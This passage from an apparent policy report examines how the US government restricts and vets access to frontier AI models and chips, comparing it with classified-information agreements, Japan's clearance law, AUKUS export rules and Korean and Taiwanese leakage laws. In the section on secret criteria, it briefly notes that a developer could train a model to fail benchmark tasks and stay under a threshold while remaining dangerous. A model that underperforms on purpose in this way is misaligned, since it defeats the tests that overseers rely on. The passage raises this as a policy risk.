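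No law required OpenAI to wait, but its managers had just seen Anthropic come under export controls three days after it went ahead with Fable 5. By one official's account, Anthropic did so after officials had asked it to pause. Even one such case can lead a company to treat a request as an instruction.

Those export controls do not contradict the text of the order's disclaimer, although Conner calls them a stark contradiction. The disclaimer covers only Section 3, and the Commerce Department acted under export laws that predate the order. The disclaimer therefore does not protect developers from the power that officials actually used.

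A developer can decline the review, and nobody has announced a penalty for doing so. The Congressional Research Service lists this as a weakness and says the process would miss important models if major developers stayed out, officials defined coverage too narrowly or the review were too short. Even some of Trump's allies thought the administration was too restrictive. David Sacks, who had defended its handling of Anthropic, warned in June that limiting access to the best models departed from the president's pro-innovation strategy, according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026).

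The choice of partners looks like the least voluntary part of the process. AP's *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026) reported that Mythos 5 had come back only for American organisations with federal approval. CNBC later reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that the government was now deciding which organisations could use restricted models. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, which relays the CNBC report, says that Anthropic's Glasswing list and OpenAI's equivalent list for its Daybreak programme both need official approval. The White House maintains that participation is voluntary.

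For the strongest closed models, the process already works much like licensing, though officials could drop it without changing any law. It is probably worse for foreign organisations than formal licensing. A company refused an ordinary export licence receives a decision and can appeal. Under Executive Order 14409, a foreign organisation cannot apply itself because the developer deals with the government on its behalf, and the order includes the usual clause denying anyone a right to enforce it in court.

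Conner accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and he wants Congress to authorise temporary restrictions with compulsory disclosure and review by judges. Disclosure would help partner countries as well as American developers, because foreign governments could at least read why officials had restricted a model.

### What the Five Countries promised

Allies got one public commitment that summer. On 25 and 26 August, the domestic security ministers of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand met in Sydney. Their countries make up the Five Eyes intelligence alliance and have shared secrets for decades, so they would be the most likely governments to get early access to American models.

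In the communiqué *Five Country Ministerial 2026* (Australian Department of Home Affairs, 2026), the ministers committed to working more closely with the AI industry, "including enabling timely access to frontier models". They discussed what such models mean for national security and public safety, and which characteristics of a model might call for more government scrutiny. They also compared lessons from tabletop exercises, in which officials talk through an imagined crisis.

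The ministers said timely access was meant to "support secure innovation and strengthen cyber security". This closely resembles the stated purpose of choosing trusted partners in Trump's order, and the ministers may have borrowed the language. If they did, the allied governments could have understood the promise as a place on the list, but the communiqué does not promise one. The ministers gave no date, did not define "timely", and did not specify whether access was for governments, their testers or the companies that run power and water. They did not set a common security standard that would qualify a country for access, or announce plans to write one. They reported discussing which models need scrutiny but gave no conclusion.

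The ministers also warned in the communiqué that hostile states exploit foreign investment, supply chains and vendors. American officials had raised a similar worry about SK Telecom's affiliates in June. The ministers did not connect this threat with access to AI models, although a shared way of checking ownership would have been an obvious first step.

### Britain waits its turn

Britain set up its AI Security Institute (AISI) in 2023. Developers voluntarily let it test their strongest models before release, and Bloomberg describes it as the world's best-funded government AI body of its kind.

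By September it had not had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1. Its director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged this in a letter to a parliamentary committee but added that it had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*. Anthropic had announced that Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of American organisations, and that it was working with the government to extend access to more domestic and international partners. The company had given almost the same assurance about Mythos 5 at the end of June.

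On 24 September Politico reported the likely reason. The White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) gives the fullest account of Politico's story. A British official confirmed the story to Bloomberg the next day, in a report carried by Business Standard as *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. The timing was awkward for Prime Minister Andy Burnham, who had met Trump in New York two days before the story broke and had been promoting AISI as a leader in AI safety.

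A senior administration official told Politico that the United States wanted to review new models and make sure its own systems were secure before sharing the models with partners. The official's other reasons were that the developers are American and that this had been "our policy with every new frontier model". No official publicly claimed that AISI had leaked anything or that its security was poor.

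This rule set the order of access, and it would apply equally to a partner with perfect security. If a new model can find flaws that earlier models missed, each additional user slightly raises the chance that someone will exploit those flaws before American agencies have used the model to find and repair them in their own networks. Britain would still have been behind the US government in the queue even if it had changed its laws, vetted its staff again and rebuilt its networks. SK Telecom's case was different because officials objected to that particular user.

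The claim that the policy applied to every new model is hard to check because the policy is unpublished. OpenAI submitted an Astra model to the American testers, and AISI also tested GPT-6 Astra before release, so that model fits the claim if the Americans went first. Fable 5 does not obviously fit, because AISI helped test its safeguards before its release on 9 June, two months before the framework was completed. The policy probably dates from the summer.

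Making Britain wait had drawbacks for both countries. AISI's tests give developers a second chance to find weaknesses before the public does, and Altman said in September that working closely with the safety institutes in the US, Britain and elsewhere would become more important as models improve. Britain also has its own networks to repair. Its AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said in October that frontier AI had turned up over 1,000 possible security flaws in two government trials. If a new model finds flaws that the previous one missed, delaying Britain's access leaves those flaws open for longer.

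On 11 October The Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed the request, and that developers could again give AISI early access without getting into trouble with Washington. Representatives for Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic had not immediately responded, according to Reuters' summary in The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). The next day Narayan announced in a speech that Britain had worked with the US government to "retain access" to the most powerful models before release. He credited a recent summit with King Charles III for bringing ministers and technology executives together, according to Bloomberg's report in NDTV Profit, *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*.

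The Telegraph wrote that Narayan had lobbied for the change. None of these accounts mentions a new British safeguard that persuaded the Americans, and if the stated reason for the request was the real one, no safeguard could have persuaded them. The accounts also don't make clear whether British testers can now work at the same time as American testers or must still wait for them to finish. Asked how durable the arrangement was, Narayan said that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". He had good reason to be cautious, because in July Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) had already described American policy on frontier models as recurring "flip-flopping".

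### Secret or published criteria

The White House has good reasons to keep the benchmark secret. A developer that knew the tasks could train a model to fail them and stay below the threshold, while the model remained dangerous at other tasks. The tasks might also reveal attack methods that the NSA wants to keep secret. Publishing only the threshold would do less damage, but developers could still aim just below it.

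Applicants could also game published requirements for partners. If officials announced that they would reject any company more than 25 per cent owned from China, a front company could arrange to be 24 per cent owned, or put the excess in a relative's name. A ministry could adopt every policy on a published checklist and then ignore them all.

The argument is much weaker for countries than for models, however, because most of what a provider wants from a country is hard to fake. A government that meets published criteria by passing a law against leaking AI secrets, vetting staff and recording who used each account becomes a safer partner, which is presumably why the provider set the criteria. Secret criteria cannot have this effect, since no parliament will pay for improvements that nobody has asked for.

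Because the process is secret, a rejected country also cannot tell whether the problem was a weak law, a suspect company or a trade dispute, and the provider cannot easily show that security was the reason. Conner writes that, without public rules, the administration could name one American political party a trusted partner before an election and refuse the other. Officials could similarly use early access as a bargaining chip with foreign governments, and a government that suspected this would have little reason to spend money on better safeguards.

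Unwritten rules also favour countries with influence. Britain had a minister who could lobby in Washington, a royal summit and a testing institute that American developers value, and it regained access within three weeks of the Politico story. A smaller ally with equally good security might have waited much longer.

Officials could publish the criteria a partner must meet, while keeping secret the benchmark tasks and any intelligence about particular companies. A more cautious option is to share the criteria with allied governments in confidence, much as the White House previewed the framework to selected companies. Governments could then prepare, but the hospitals, banks and universities that would have to do much of the work could not read the criteria.

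Neither option would have helped Britain in September, because its place in the queue did not depend on its safeguards. To help an ally in that position, the United States would have to publish a rule about timing, such as one that lets a qualified ally's testers start a fixed number of days after American testing begins.

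## How states already certify a partner's safeguards

The conditions a partner must meet to receive military secrets are already public. Governments usually write them into an information security agreement, a treaty-level promise between two states to protect each other's classified information to an agreed standard. Such an agreement does not oblige either side to share anything, but it often makes sharing possible. When the Philippines signed one with the United States in November 2024, its defence department said the country would gain access to "higher capabilities and big-ticket items", according to GMA Network.

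### An agreement step by step

The United States and Japan signed an agreement on protecting classified military information in August 2007. Washington had been pressing for it since 2005, and the two countries were developing a missile defence system together, according to Dawn's *Japan, US sign defence secret deal*. Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs publishes the text in Japanese and English as *秘密軍事情報の保護のための秘密保持の措置に関する日本国政府とアメリカ合衆国政府との間の協定*. Its steps are easiest to follow with an example, such as an American report on a missile-defence radar that must reach an engineer at a Japanese manufacturer.

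The report first needs a classification that both sides understand. American Top Secret corresponds to Japan's Kimitsu, Secret to Gokuhi and Confidential to Hi, with parallel labels for Japanese defence secrets. The Japanese side stamps the report with its own label and the name of the country that supplied it, so anyone who later opens the file knows whose permission matters. The report travels through government channels, either in two sealed envelopes or with encryption suited to its level. The final recipient of a paper copy signs a receipt that goes back to the sender. Any computer system that stores the report needs security accreditation from the government that runs the system.

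A Japanese official can read the report only if they have a security clearance and their duties require it. Under this need-to-know rule, a cleared general whose work does not involve radar has no right to see the report. Each office keeps a register of the people who may see such material, makes only as many copies as its work requires, and uses cleared translators.

Before the report goes to the manufacturer, the Japanese government must make sure that the company and its buildings can protect it. Many countries record this finding as a facility clearance. The engineer and any colleagues who need the report must hold personal clearances on the same terms as officials, and Japanese inspectors must check each site at first and periodically afterwards.

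Japan may not give the report to a government, company or person in a third country, or use it for a different purpose, without written American approval. If Japan loses the report or suspects that it has, it must tell the Americans immediately. It must then investigate and send them the results and the steps it has taken to prevent a repeat.

The United States can check some of this itself, but not through surprise inspections. Its security representatives may visit only after consultation, at agreed places and in a "mutually satisfactory manner". A visitor can confirm that the safe, the register and the signed receipts exist, but not that nobody photographed a page. Japan also has a duty to report losses, but the United States depends on its willingness to admit them.

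The agreement sets no punishments of its own. Its protections apply only where they are consistent with the recipient's national law, and each side must notify the other of legal changes that would affect those protections. The partner's domestic law therefore matters at least as much as the agreement, and Japan's law had a gap.

### Japan's clearance system for economic secrets

Japan's older secrets law covers defence, diplomacy, espionage and counterterrorism. A government study of weak points in the power grid or chip supply could easily fall outside those fields, and then nobody could get a clearance to read it. A new law covering such information took effect on 16 May 2025, as Kyodo's *Japan launches economic security clearance system amid privacy woes* reported. It was meant to bring Japan's information security standards into line with those of Western countries, according to Jiji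 Press' *Japan Clears 18 Officials to Handle Economic Security Info* (2026).

Japan's *Act on the Protection and the Utilization of Critical Economic Security Information* (Japanese Law Translation, 2024) lets ministries designate information about essential public services and the supply chains of critical products, including software. The information may concern plans to protect these systems, their vulnerabilities, related innovative technologies, or material from foreign governments about protecting them. It must be unpublished, and its disclosure must risk damaging national security. A designation lasts up to five years and can be renewed, normally to a maximum of 30 years in total. The sectors covered include AI, electric power, telecommunications, finance and semiconductors, according to Asia Business Daily's *Japan Implements Economic Security Information Handler Evaluation System*.

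Anyone who handles this information needs a clearance, except ministers and some other senior politicians. The Cabinet Office normally investigates, and the ministry concerned then decides. Investigators examine seven matters:

- links to espionage or sabotage against the country's economic foundations
- criminal and disciplinary records
- past mishandling of information
- drug use
- mental illness
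- drinking
- debts and other financial circumstances

To check for links to espionage, they also collect the names, birth dates, addresses and nationalities of close relatives, in-laws and anyone else in the household. They may question acquaintances and request records from public and private bodies. A clearance lasts ten years, and other ministries can rely on the same investigation.

Nobody can be investigated without consent, but critics told Kyodo that the checks could still invade people's privacy unjustifiably. Company staff may also be less free to refuse, because the ministry tells their employer if they do.

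A company can receive designated information if it has suitable facilities and signs a contract with the ministry. The contract must specify which workers will handle the information, who will supervise its protection, and how the company will equip its premises and train its staff. Japan can also share the information with foreign governments, provided they protect it to an equivalent standard.

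Japan's Cabinet Office gave the first official figures in its annual report to parliament, *重要経済安保情報の指定及びその解除、適性評価の実施並びに適合事業者の認定の状況に関する報告* (2026), which covers May to December 2025. Nine agencies made 20 designations, one of which the communications ministry later lifted. The subjects included quantum technology information from a foreign government, the encryption of Japan's navigation satellites, and an analysis of the stations where international submarine cables come ashore. Agencies asked the Cabinet Office to investigate 217 people, but only 18 had been cleared by the end of the year, 17 of whom worked at the Cabinet Office. Nobody failed, but three people refused consent and two withdrew it.

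All 18 were officials. No company had qualified to receive information, and no company employee had been assessed.

The figure of 18 understates how many people could handle the material. Until May 2026, agencies could assign officials to it without the new clearance, and staff with a recent clearance under the older secrets law may also handle it. The absence of companies is more serious, since companies run most of the systems the law is meant to protect. The outside experts whose comments accompany the report asked the government to find out why, and suggested looking at whether firms knew about the scheme, whether its requirements were too burdensome, and whether ministries had anything they wanted to share. They also worried that agencies would set different standards for companies.

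The Japanese Cabinet Office's *「重要経済安保情報の指定及びその解除並びに重要経済安保情報行政文書ファイル等の管理について独立公文書管理監等がとった措置の概要に関する報告」のポイント* (2026) summarises a later check, running to the end of March 2026, by the government's independent public-records inspector. The inspector held 17 hearings and site visits, found 12 designations proper and asked for one correction. Staff at the Public Security Intelligence Agency had marked whole pages of four documents as secret without showing which passages were secret. Leaking such information is a crime, so staff need to know exactly what they may not repeat.

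Reports like these are useful to an American official assessing Japan, partly because they disclose mistakes. In one case, the nuclear regulator gave the Cabinet Office the personal details of somebody who had refused to be investigated. But the inspector checks whether officials designate, mark and store information correctly, not whether any of it has reached a foreign spy service.

Japan may tighten the system further. In December 2025 a ruling party policy body approved a plan to let ministries also classify economic security information under the older secrets law, according to Jiji Press's *Japan to Add Economic Security to Scope of Designated Secrets* (2025).

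### The AUKUS test of export controls

A partner can protect classified papers well and still lose military technology through trade, because much of that technology is not classified. The United States controls it through the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), under which a company normally needs a State Department licence to send military equipment or technical data abroad. The department decided about 25,000 licence applications, worth roughly $200 billion, in the 2026 fiscal year, according to ExecutiveGov's *ITAR Sprint Advances General License, Faster Reviews*.

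By 2023, lawmakers, defence companies and allies were complaining that US export licences slowed AUKUS, the security partnership of Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States. That December, Congress offered Australia and the United Kingdom an exemption. To qualify, each country had to give American exporters a comparable exemption, and the United States had to certify that the country's export controls were "comparable" to its own.

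The Arms Export Control Act defines "comparable" fairly specifically. The partner must require American approval before anyone passes American-origin items to a third country, and it must get binding promises from the final users about using and transferring them. It must also keep its own list of controlled items and something like a watchlist of suspect buyers, and share trade records and background information on companies with American investigators. The Act also recommends controls on know-how sent electronically, on arms brokers, and on what foreign nationals may learn.

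Most of this test concerns the partner's written laws, which are the easiest part of its system for an outsider to check. An official in Washington can read a statute, but needs to see years of cases to learn whether the partner catches people who break it.

Neither country had passed certification by 1 May 2024, when the State Department proposed the text of the exemption. The department described the proposal as preparation for a final rule "following any positive certification" (release reposted by Public, 2024).

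Australia had more to change than Britain. Its controls had mainly covered technology leaving the country, so an Australian company could often share controlled know-how with a foreigner in Sydney without a permit. The Defence Trade Controls Amendment Act 2024 made sharing without a permit an offence, much like the American rule on deemed exports, with exceptions for citizens of many friendly countries. It also created offences for passing on controlled items that had already left Australia and for providing certain military services to foreigners. In return, it removed permit requirements for most trade with the United States and Britain. Britain relied more on existing law, including the National Security Act 2023, and issued a general licence letting its exporters supply approved users in the other two countries without individual permits.

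The United States approved the exemption in mid-August 2024, about eight months after Congress had offered it, and the US State Department (2024) published the rule on 20 August. According to the UK government's *AUKUS*, the exemption did not cover everyone in the two countries, because the parties must belong to the Authorised User Community, which began on 2 September 2024. American officials had certified both each country and the individual recipients.

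Certification reduced the paperwork for each transfer. The State Department dropped a proposed requirement that users obtain a certificate promising not to pass on major military equipment or classified items, according to Crowell & Moring's *DDTC Publishes ITAR Amendments to Implement the AUKUS Exemption*. The department also relaxed the rules for some dual nationals of Australia and Britain, according to Mondaq's *Export control exemptions facilitate US defense and sensitive technology trade*.

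Technologies on the department's Excluded Technologies List, such as sensitive missile technology, still need a licence. PolicyRisk's *US, UK, Australia Simplify Defense Item Trade Exemptions* reports the department's estimate that the list would keep about 18 per cent of licence requests for Australia and Britain outside the exemption. Because that is a share of requests, it is a poor measure of how much of the most valuable technology the two countries can now get freely. Two of America's closest allies rewrote or opened up their export rules and still did not get everything, which suggests that even a partner with excellent safeguards should not expect to receive a frontier model's weights.

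The arrangement has changed only modestly since. The US State Department's final rule, published at the end of December 2025, confirmed that national government departments in Australia and Britain can use the exemption. It also added a separate exemption for supplies to the three countries' armed forces but left the excluded list unchanged, according to Hogan Lovells' *US Department of State issues Final Rule implementing AUKUS exemptions*. The department will review the list every year for the first five years.

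Other rules have changed faster. In June 2026 the partners announced their first major joint technology project outside the submarine programme, to develop equipment for underwater drones. Three months later the State Department took some underwater drones off the arms list and asked for comments on widening related exemptions, according to Mondaq's *State Department Issues Two New Rules Amending The ITAR* (2026).

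The department also plans a general licence that would approve shipments of certain military items in advance for "highly trusted" governments, ExecutiveGov reported in November. If officials choose those governments without a published test like the AUKUS one, the category will be undefined, like "trusted partners" in Trump's AI order.

### Where commercial AI fits

AI made for the armed forces fits these arrangements well because defence ministries know who worked on it and can classify it. In June 2026, Australian and British ministers reported that algorithms designed under AUKUS had run on an Australian patrol aircraft for the first time, speeding up the analysis of sonar data (Australian Department of Defence, *Joint Statement from UK and Australia on the Australia-UK Ministerial Consultations (AUKMIN)*, 2026). However, the models that partners most want are commercial products.

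The US–Japan agreement covers classified defence-related information that a government body produces, commissions or holds. A commercial model does not qualify just because it could help someone attack a military network. The agreement is also written for secrets that pass between governments, whereas a Japanese bank with hosted access sends its prompts straight to the developer. If a thief took over the bank's account, Japan would not have broken the agreement and would have no duty under it to tell the United States.

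Weights would be the easiest part of a model to bring under such rules because they are a definite set of files. Officials could register each copy, keep it in an accredited data centre and destroy it afterwards. But the US government would first have to hold or commission a copy and classify it. That makes little sense for a model the developer also sells to the public, though it would make more sense for a version built for government use.

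A model's answers are harder to mark as secret, because they do not exist until someone uses the model. Japan's law partly solves this. A ministry can designate information that it expects a company's research to produce, notify the company, and have it treat the results as secret from the start. A ministry could do this if a Japanese power company used an American model to search its control systems for flaws. The power company would first have to qualify under the scheme, which no company had done by the end of 2025. The designation would also depend on Japan's judgement of the danger to Japan, and the American government would have no right to insist on it, even if it was worried about the same answers.

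The resulting list of flaws clearly falls within the law's subject matter, which includes vulnerabilities. But secrecy could hinder repairs. If a designated flaw were in software made by a German company, the Japanese power company could not simply tell the German company about it. If the list had come from the US government as classified military information, Japan would need written American approval to pass it on. Waiting for permission gives attackers more time to find the flaw themselves. Japanese ministries must lift a designation promptly when it is no longer justified, for instance after users have installed a repair, but a system built around five-year periods will struggle to keep up with software that changes weekly.

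Control over test results depends on who did the testing. The NSA's benchmark for frontier models is classified, so if the United States gave Britain the tasks or the scores, ordinary rules for classified information would apply. When Britain's AI Security Institute tests a model borrowed from an American developer, its notes are British. Britain can classify them, and the developer can impose conditions by contract, but the US government would have a weak claim to control them under an agreement like the one with Japan because it did not produce them. Australia and Britain recently signed a memorandum on AI safety and security, which their ministers said was for cooperating on research, emerging risks and testing methods. A shared rule on who owns and protects test results would be a sensible addition.

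The AUKUS exemption does not cover commercial AI either. It applies to military items under the State Department's rules, while the Commerce Department controls commercial AI. Commerce relaxed its own rules for Australia and Britain in 2024, but its June 2026 order made no exception for either country, although both had passed the comparability test.

Some of the older procedures would still work well for unclassified AI. A developer could require a partner organisation to keep a register of users, limit access to people who need it for their work, and get consent before sharing the AI's answers with anyone in a third country. The duty to report even a suspected loss immediately would be especially valuable, because developers can close stolen accounts quickly. However, these would only be contract terms. If an employee sold access anyway, the developer could sue the organisation or cut it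 off, but prosecutors could act only if the partner country's laws on trade secrets and sensitive technology covered what the employee had sold.

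## Laws against leakage and diversion

If an engineer at a power company sold a competitor the list of flaws that an American model had found in the company's control systems, South Korean prosecutors could choose from three main laws. Yoon & Yang's *Espionage Law Amendment in 70 Years* (2026), a law firm's guide for companies, lists them as the Industrial Technology Protection Act, the National High-Tech Strategic Industries Act and the Unfair Competition Prevention Act.

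### What South Korean law protects

The Industrial Technology Protection Act, which parliament passed in 2006, gives its strongest protection to "national core technologies" on an official list kept by the trade ministry. In 2024 the list had about 75 entries in 13 fields, including semiconductors, displays, shipbuilding, nuclear power and robots. AI was not a separate field, but the list covered the stacked memory chips that AI processors need. The High-Tech Strategic Industries Act has a shorter list, which began with semiconductors, displays, batteries and biotechnology. The Unfair Competition Prevention Act has no list and protects any trade secret, meaning useful information that is not public and that its owner has taken steps to keep secret.

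The lists suit technology that Korean organisations hold. An American model that a Korean company only uses over a network would be hard to fit into them. The engineer's list of flaws would probably count as the power company's trade secret, and so would the model's weights if the developer placed a copy in Korea. A login is harder to classify because it is a permission, not a technology. Prosecutors might have to treat the sale of a login as fraud or computer misuse, with lighter penalties than for leaking a core technology. To reassure a provider, a partner could make it a specific offence to pass on restricted access to a foreign AI system. This would take little effort, and any outsider could read the statute.

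The ministry also controls lawful transfers of core technologies. If the state helped pay for the research, the owner needs approval before exporting the technology or selling the company to a foreign buyer. If the owner paid for all of the research, it only has to notify the ministry, which can still block the export or sale. The takeover rules matter because a buyer who owns the company gets its engineers and files without exporting anything.

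Companies that hold core technologies must restrict entry to the places where they keep them, have staff who handle them sign confidentiality agreements, and report leaks to the ministry and the intelligence service. Anyone who takes a core technology abroad faces at least three years in prison. An amendment that took effect in July 2025 raised the maximum fine from 1.5 billion to 6.5 billion won (about $4.7 million) and let courts award victims up to five times their losses. It also made cases easier to prove. Prosecutors previously had to show that the suspect's purpose was to have the technology used abroad, but now they only have to show that the suspect knew it would be.

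Taiwan's law covers fewer technologies and sets longer minimum sentences. Since 2022 its National Security Act has punished taking "national core key technologies" abroad with five to twelve years in prison. The first list of these technologies, from December 2023, had 22 entries in defence, space, agriculture, semiconductors and information security. In August 2025 Taiwanese prosecutors used the law against three current and former employees of the chipmaker TSMC, whom they accused of stealing details of its most advanced process to help Tokyo Electron, a Japanese supplier. Tokyo Electron said it had dismissed an employee over the matter and had found no sign that the information reached other companies. A provider should want a partner's law to cover cases like this one, because it may have agreed to share a model with Taiwan but not with a company in Japan, even if Japan is a friendly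 country.

Strict laws also burden honest companies. The law firm Yoon & Yang warns that routine reports to a foreign head office, or technical data shared with an overseas affiliate, could now be mistaken for disclosing state secrets, because South Korea widened its espionage law in September 2026. The firm advises companies to sort their information by legal category and rewrite their rules for sharing it. A Korean subsidiary of an American AI developer would have to do the same, even if it shared information only with its parent company's engineers in California.

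### What the case counts mean

South Korea's police reported 149 cases of technology leakage in 2023 (22 of them involving leaks abroad), 123 in 2024 (27 abroad) and 179 in 2025 (33 abroad). More than four in five of the 2025 cases were domestic, typically an employee taking files to a Korean competitor.

Foreign cases rose by half in two years, but this doesn't show that more technology left the country. The 2025 amendment widened the offence and drew attention to it, so police may have looked harder and companies may have reported more. Cases also surface years after the leak, so a year's figures can include much older leaks. One former Samsung manager joined the Chinese memory maker CXMT in 2016 and, according to prosecutors, took process data with him. They arrested him in December 2023, and a Seoul court sentenced him to seven years in February 2025.

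Falling numbers would be just as ambiguous. The number of convictions is a little more informative, because it shows whether prosecutors can prove what they allege. Of the 33 first-instance judgments under the Industrial Technology Protection Act in 2021, 20 were acquittals, nine were suspended sentences, two were fines and two were prison terms, according to the Federation of Korean Industries, a business lobby. Some of the defendants were presumably innocent, but a conviction is also difficult when a company will not describe its secret in open court. A spy service would notice that the likely punishment for those convicted was a suspended sentence. In 2024 South Korea's sentencing commission raised the recommended maximum for taking a core technology abroad to 18 years, so newer judgments may well be harsher.

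An American official judging the system would learn more from how the cases began than from how many there were. If employers reported nearly all of them, the police are probably missing the leaks that employers miss. Cases that began with a customs record, an odd payment or a tip from another government would be better evidence that the authorities are looking for leaks. The time between each leak and its discovery would also help, and South Korea could publish it without revealing any secrets.

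### Who is renting the chips

The United States requires sellers of advanced chips to find out who will use them, rather than relying solely on a partner country's laws.

Chinese companies that could not buy the best American chips could still rent them abroad. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand suddenly became regular top-ten importers, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). The November 2026 rule on such rentals, Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), sets a threshold for companies from restricted countries of 12 million units of total processing performance. Regulators calculate this score for each chip by doubling its peak rate of multiply-and-add operations and multiplying by the number of bits in each operation. An Nvidia H100 scores 15,832, so it takes 758 of them to exceed the threshold.

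Suppose an operator in Japan has two sites, and each rents 400 H100s to the same Chinese-owned company:

- One site provides 400 × 15,832, or about 6.3 million units, roughly half the threshold.
- Both sites together provide 800 × 15,832, or about 12.7 million units, which is over it.

Whether a supplier needs a licence to ship those chips to the operator depends on whether the sites are linked. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), data centres are linked if they are networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a single whole, and a digital connection is enough. If the customer had rented 350 chips at one site and 400 at the other, the total would have been just under 11.9 million and this test would not have applied. If the reading in WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI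 Chips* (2026) is right, regulators count the access of all restricted companies together, so the operator cannot avoid the test by splitting the work between two Chinese customers.

A customer could rent 700 chips from each of five unrelated operators without any operator reaching the threshold. The customer could run five smaller projects this way but would struggle to train one very large model, because the chips have to exchange results constantly and connecting the sites well enough might make them count as linked. As chips improve, fewer are needed to reach the threshold. Four racks of Nvidia's GB300 system are enough to exceed it.

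An older control, from 2023, can cover smaller data centres. The bureau now interprets it as applying to any data centre where a restricted company is the main remote user, with more than half of the computing power. If an operator owned 500 H100s and rented 300 of them to a Chinese-owned firm, it would be far below 12 million units, but the shipment would have needed a licence because the firm would have 60 per cent of the capacity.

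The seller must trace a customer's ultimate parent and find out whether someone in a restricted country directly or indirectly controls the customer. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) interprets this as going beyond formal ownership. The rule still covers a customer with no Chinese owners if it trains models for a Chinese company or supplies models to one.

Sellers have to collect this information from the data centre, including the checks it runs on its own customers. If the data centre cannot or will not provide it, the law presumes that the seller knows about a forbidden use unless the seller resolves the doubt before shipping. This gives data centres a commercial reason to know their customers, whatever the local government does. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) advises data centres to ban resale in their contracts and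 to keep the right to audit and cut off customers. But the checks are limited by the documents customers provide, because a private company has no power to search offices or bank accounts.

The rule has odd gaps. It exempts computing power used only for shopping or social media recommendations, provided the supplier reports the arrangement. It also does not cover data centres in the United States, as National Law Review notes, so a Chinese company that needs a licence to rent 800 chips in Japan might not need one under this rule to rent them in Virginia.

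Its legal basis is also uncertain, for much the same reason as the cutoff of Anthropic's foreign users in June. The bureau used to advise that providing computing capacity was a service outside the export regulations, because the provider ships nothing to the user. WilmerHale points out that the bureau had supported a bill, which Congress has not passed, to give it power over remote access. The bureau now maintains that its 2023 control always covered rentals to a data centre's main user, and it encourages companies that broke the rule to report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls such assertions contestable. A data centre in an allied country that followed the old advice may now be asked to report a violation, which gives it less reason to trust the bureau's future advice.

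### Five countries and how to leave the list

Suppliers also need a licence to send advanced chips to anyone in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever the chips are for. The bureau describes these countries as having a higher than normal risk of diversion. Recipients with an American headquarters or ultimate parent are exempt if the supplier files monthly reports naming the parties, the chips and the destination. An American cloud company can therefore equip a data centre in Malaysia without a licence, but a Malaysian competitor's supplier would need one.

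A country has no clear way off the list. According to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026), the Commerce Secretary can add countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser, but neither this guide nor Katten's mentions a procedure for removing one. The nearest thing to a published standard is what officials consider when a company applies for a licence. According to National Law Review, they weigh American security and foreign policy, how effective the country's export controls are, and how well it cooperates with the bureau on enforcement.

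A listed government can influence the last two. It could require its own permit for re-exporting the chips, record where each one is installed, prosecute false customs declarations, and admit American inspectors quickly on request. That would make licences easier to get, even if the country stayed on the list. It could also comment on the rule until 19 January 2027 and ask officials what would count as enough.

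Malaysia's experience is discouraging. In July 2025 it began requiring its own permits for exporting or transshipping American AI chips, and sixteen months later the United States listed it anyway. *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls*, in The Straits Times, reports that second finance minister Amir Hamzah Azizan said in November that Malaysia would comply with the new rule and was tightening controls. Malaysia also promised to tell data centre operators not to serve blacklisted firms. The bank CIMB estimated that the restrictions could, in the worst case, cut Malaysia's 2027 growth by 0.19 percentage points.

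Singapore does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls and acts only when someone breaks Singaporean law, for example by lying on a customs form. Its prime minister, Lawrence Wong, offered to help American officials carry out checks and said the government knew exactly how the chips inside Singapore were deployed. Head Topics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia* reports the figures he relied on: Singapore accounted for 22 per cent of Nvidia's revenue in 2025, but only 1 per cent of the chips were used there. These figures support his claim that most of the trade is only invoiced in Singapore, but they also mean that the government's knowledge of chips inside the country covers very few of those sold through it.

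A country's treatment can improve, as the United Arab Emirates' has. Since July 2026, applications to send it advanced chips have had a presumption of approval, and certain named recipients need no licence, according to Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026). For the five listed countries, a similar exemption for approved companies may be a more realistic aim than removal from the list.

The earlier AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which the government never enforced and has now rescinded, would have sorted nearly every country into tiers. The tiers were crude, but each government could see which one it was in. Eighteen close allies, including Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, would have bought advanced chips almost freely. Most other countries, including all five on the present list, would have faced caps, and arms-embargoed countries would have been largely shut out. Each customer in the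 capped countries could have bought about 1,700 advanced chips a year without a licence.

The bureau says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond by restricting imports, adding licence requirements, lowering their status in the export control system or blacklisting the companies involved.

### Megaspeed

The rule came out during a scandal about Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company and official Nvidia partner. American officials had been investigating the company for two years and suspected that it was helping Chinese companies get advanced chips. Its assets grew from $33 million in 2023 to $3 billion in 2024, according to Khaleej Times' *What is Megaspeed?* (2026).

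The Commerce and Justice Departments published an unusual account of the Megaspeed case on 16 November 2026, summarised in The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026). Commerce opened its investigation in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity, and asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. In June, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and American agents and Singaporean officers inspected the company in person and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took over the lead in a criminal investigation.

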